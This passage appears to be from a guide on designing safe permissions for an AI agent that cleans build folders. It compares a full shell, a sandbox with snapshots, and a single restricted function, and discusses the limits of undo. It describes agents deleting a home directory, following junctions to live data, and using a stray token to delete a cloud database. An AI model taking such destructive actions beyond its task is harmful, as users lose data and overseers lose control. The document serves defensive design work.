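With a **full shell**, the agent runs any command under Ana's account, without asking. With a **sandbox and snapshots**, it can run any command but can change files only in `/home/ana/app`, its commands have no internet access, and a program outside the sandbox takes a snapshot before each command. With **one function**, it has no shell at all. It can see the names, dates and sizes of the build folders, and it can ask the function to retire one of them. The function then does the following:

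1. It resolves every link in the path to find the folder's real location.
2. It checks that this location is a single build inside `/home/ana/app/builds`. It compares whole folder names, because the text `/home/ana/app/builds-final` also begins with the permitted path.
3. It lists the files without entering any linked folder, and gives Ana the list.
4. It moves the build to a holding area that the agent can't change, much as an antivirus program quarantines a file.
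5. After 30 days, a separate program deletes the build, again without following links.

The table shows how three earlier accidents would have turned out under each design. Nobody has run this comparison as an experiment. The outcomes are inferred from what each design permits, assuming that the sandbox and the function work as intended.

| What goes wrong | Full shell | Sandbox and snapshots | One function |
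|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes `$HOME`, thinking it is a temporary folder | Ana loses her home directory | Ana loses files in the project, and the snapshot restores them | The function rejects the path |
| A build contains a junction to live data | The deletion can follow it and remove the data | The sandbox protects data outside the project, and the snapshot restores data inside it | The junction moves with the build, and the data stays |
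| A file contains a token that can delete a cloud database | The agent can delete the database | The request fails while the internet is off | The agent can't read the file or send a request |

The `$HOME` mistake does some damage even in the sandbox, because Ana's project is inside her home directory and `rm -rf` continues after an error. It fails to delete her photographs, then deletes what it can in the project folder. Without a snapshot, she could lose all the work she hasn't saved elsewhere.

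When the model uses the one function, an unset variable can't cause this mistake, because no shell interprets the text the model supplies. If the model supplied `$HOME` as a folder name, the function would look for a build with that name and find none. If it supplied `/home/ana`, the path would fail the location check.

In the junction case, the snapshot has to include the live data, because a snapshot of the project alone would contain the link but not the files it points to. The one-function design can also fail here if its programmer carelessly lets the program that empties the holding area follow junctions. Ana would then lose the same data 30 days later.

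The sandbox's protection against the stray token depends on its internet setting. If Ana turns on general internet access so the agent can download packages, the agent can also send the deletion request, and she can't restore the cloud database from a snapshot of her computer. She could limit the connection to the package site, make the token file unreadable to the agent, or do both.

The model is the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from its permissions. The one-function agent is a general-purpose model, but it can do less damage here than a small specialised model with a full shell. A specialised model limited to the same function might choose the right builds more or less often, but it could not reach Ana's photographs either.

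Ana gives up most of the reason for using an agent. If an old video or a browser's cache is filling the disk, the one-function agent can't find it. It also can't open a build to see whether it works, or handle builds that a colleague put in another folder. Somebody has to write and test another function for each new kind of clean-up. Files in the holding area also continue to take up disk space for 30 days unless the area is on another drive or Ana empties it herself.

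Under this arrangement, some jobs don't need a model. If Ana wants to remove every build older than 90 days, an ordinary script can call the same function. A model is useful if she asks it to keep "the versions we sent to customers" and it has her release notes, but it may misread the notes and retire the wrong build. Ana then has 30 days to notice, which is enough for a build she uses every week but may not be for one she needs once a year.

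### What undo can't reach

An agent's action may be unsafe even if it has an undo command. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether they can be restored exactly, need a compensating action, are difficult to recover from, or are irreversible. It argues that a claim of exact restoration requires the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so, protection for later work, and limits that exclude irreversible effects elsewhere. Its experiments found exceptions among actions that seemed recoverable, including one with unfinished merges in Git. The paper says it hasn't shown that such a system reduces harm in real use.

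Local snapshots don't cover remote services, and a sandbox around shell commands may not cover a service that the agent reaches through a separate connection. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks before taking an action on such a service if the tool's description labels the action as destructive. This rule doesn't apply if the tool's author didn't include that label.

Restoring a snapshot can cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, explains how. Suppose an agent pays a bill, something else fails, and the user restores the agent to an earlier state. The agent then has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. Because it writes a slightly different request the second time, the bank may not recognise the duplicate. A restored agent could repeat a deletion in the same way and remove a folder that the user had just replaced.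 To prevent this, the software needs a record of outside actions that survives the restoration. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 included any way to roll back.

Sent messages also can't be recalled. If an agent emails the wrong file to a customer, deleting the sender's copy doesn't remove it from the customer's inbox. Such mistakes have to be prevented before sending, by withholding permission to send, asking a person to approve the message or holding it for a few minutes.

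Leaked data can't be taken back either, because the person who received it keeps a copy. Changing a leaked password makes the copy useless, but a patient can't change a leaked medical history. An agent that only needs to delete old build folders should therefore have no access to medical records.
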